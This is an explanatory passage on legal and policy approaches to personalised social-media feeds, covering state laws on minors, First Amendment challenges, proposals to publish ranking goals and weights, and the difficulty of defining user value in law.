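Some US states have tried to regulate personalised feeds. In 2024, California passed a law that bars platforms from giving minors such feeds without a parent's consent, and New York passed a similar one, the SAFE for Kids Act. These laws restrict the use of information about a person to select posts, so a platform could comply by switching to a chronological feed but not by giving replies less weight in its ranking.

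The industry group NetChoice challenged California's law before Meta did. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had required Meta to take part itself in any challenge to how the rules on personalised feeds apply to it. Meta sued in November 2025, and Google filed its own suit. According to PPC Land, Meta and TikTok lost a case about a California law on 5 August 2026, when a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. Higher courts may rule differently.

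The free speech objection is that choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing, like choosing the stories for a newspaper's front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted much of this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own standards about what to show. It did not decide whether the argument also covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

A company's objective may affect its legal protection. The more a feed relies on predicted clicks and replies, the harder it is to describe as the company's own message. Adding quality ratings or demoting misinformation would strengthen the company's claim that it is editing. Feeds usually combine engagement predictions with such judgements, so courts will have to decide how much editorial judgement is enough for protection. A law aimed only at engagement ranking might also encourage companies to add only as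 much editorial judgement as they need to qualify for that protection.

The US Constitution also limits the government's power to make companies speak, so disclosure rules can be challenged too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found part of a California law probably unconstitutional because it made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule that a company must publish the weight its system gives a like might be easier to defend, since that weight is a fact about the system rather than an opinion on a disputed subject.

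### Publishing the goals and testing for longer

In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that platforms publish the data and weights behind their recommendations, and the measures they use to assess long-term value to users and to judge their product teams. Its expert group included Narayanan, Stray, Iyer and Allen.

At the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg and Lanier disagreed about whether Instagram's teams still had time goals, and jurors had to work it out from old emails and one performance review. A yearly list of team goals would answer that question directly, and it would reveal less about the system than its code does. Companies could leave time off the official list and keep tracking it anyway, so an auditor would also need to see the results that managers use to approve ranking changes.

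The group also wants platforms to make feeds designed for long-term value available to everyone and the default for minors, which the Meta settlement doesn't require. It also wants them to exempt some users from design changes for a year or more and publish audited results. Such a test could detect the accumulated effect of many small changes, as well as benefits that take time to appear, like those Iyer described at Facebook.

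Sample size would be no obstacle for a large platform. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting an effect as small as the 0.03 standard deviations in the six-month trial takes about

16 / 0.03² ≈ 18,000

survey answers in each group. The harder problems are the ones that affect other A/B tests. Users who keep the old design still see posts by creators who have adapted to the new one, and people who are unhappy with either version may leave before the survey reaches them.

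Companies often object that publishing weights helps people game them, and they are partly right. Spammers could act on X's high weight for copied links in an afternoon. But secrecy didn't prevent gaming at Facebook, where publishers and political parties worked out from their own figures that arguments did well. Secret weights may even favour large publishers, who can afford to experiment. A regulator worried about spam could let platforms keep the most easily abused weights from the public if they show them to an auditor. Publishing team goals and long-term results would help spammers much less.

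### Defining user value in law

A law that required feeds to serve users' interests would have to define those interests, and the Oakland trial showed how difficult that can be. Both sides cited the same internal survey of teenagers. The states pointed out that one in five felt worse after using Meta's apps, and Meta pointed out that 41% felt positive. A legal standard would have to specify whether the larger group outweighs the smaller one, and how bad the smaller group's experience has to be before it doesn't. Anyone writing a rule about ranking would also need to know how each group would have felt with a different ranking, which the survey can't show.

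Time limits are easier to write into a judgment than rules about ranking weights. Anyone can check whether an app locked at midnight, but checking whether a ranking score served a teenager's interests would take experiments and a definition of those interests that both sides accept. This may partly explain why the settlement has so many rules about time and none about weights. However, a time limit applies equally to an hour of guitar lessons and an hour of quarrels.

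A law could also require each company to define value for itself, publish how its feed performs against that definition, and explain any change that makes the result worse. Regulators wouldn't have to choose between surveys, and the public could at least see what a company was aiming for. But companies would have an incentive to choose a definition that suits them. Meta, for example, could choose people's stated intention to return, even though people may intend to return for videos they don't consider worth their time.
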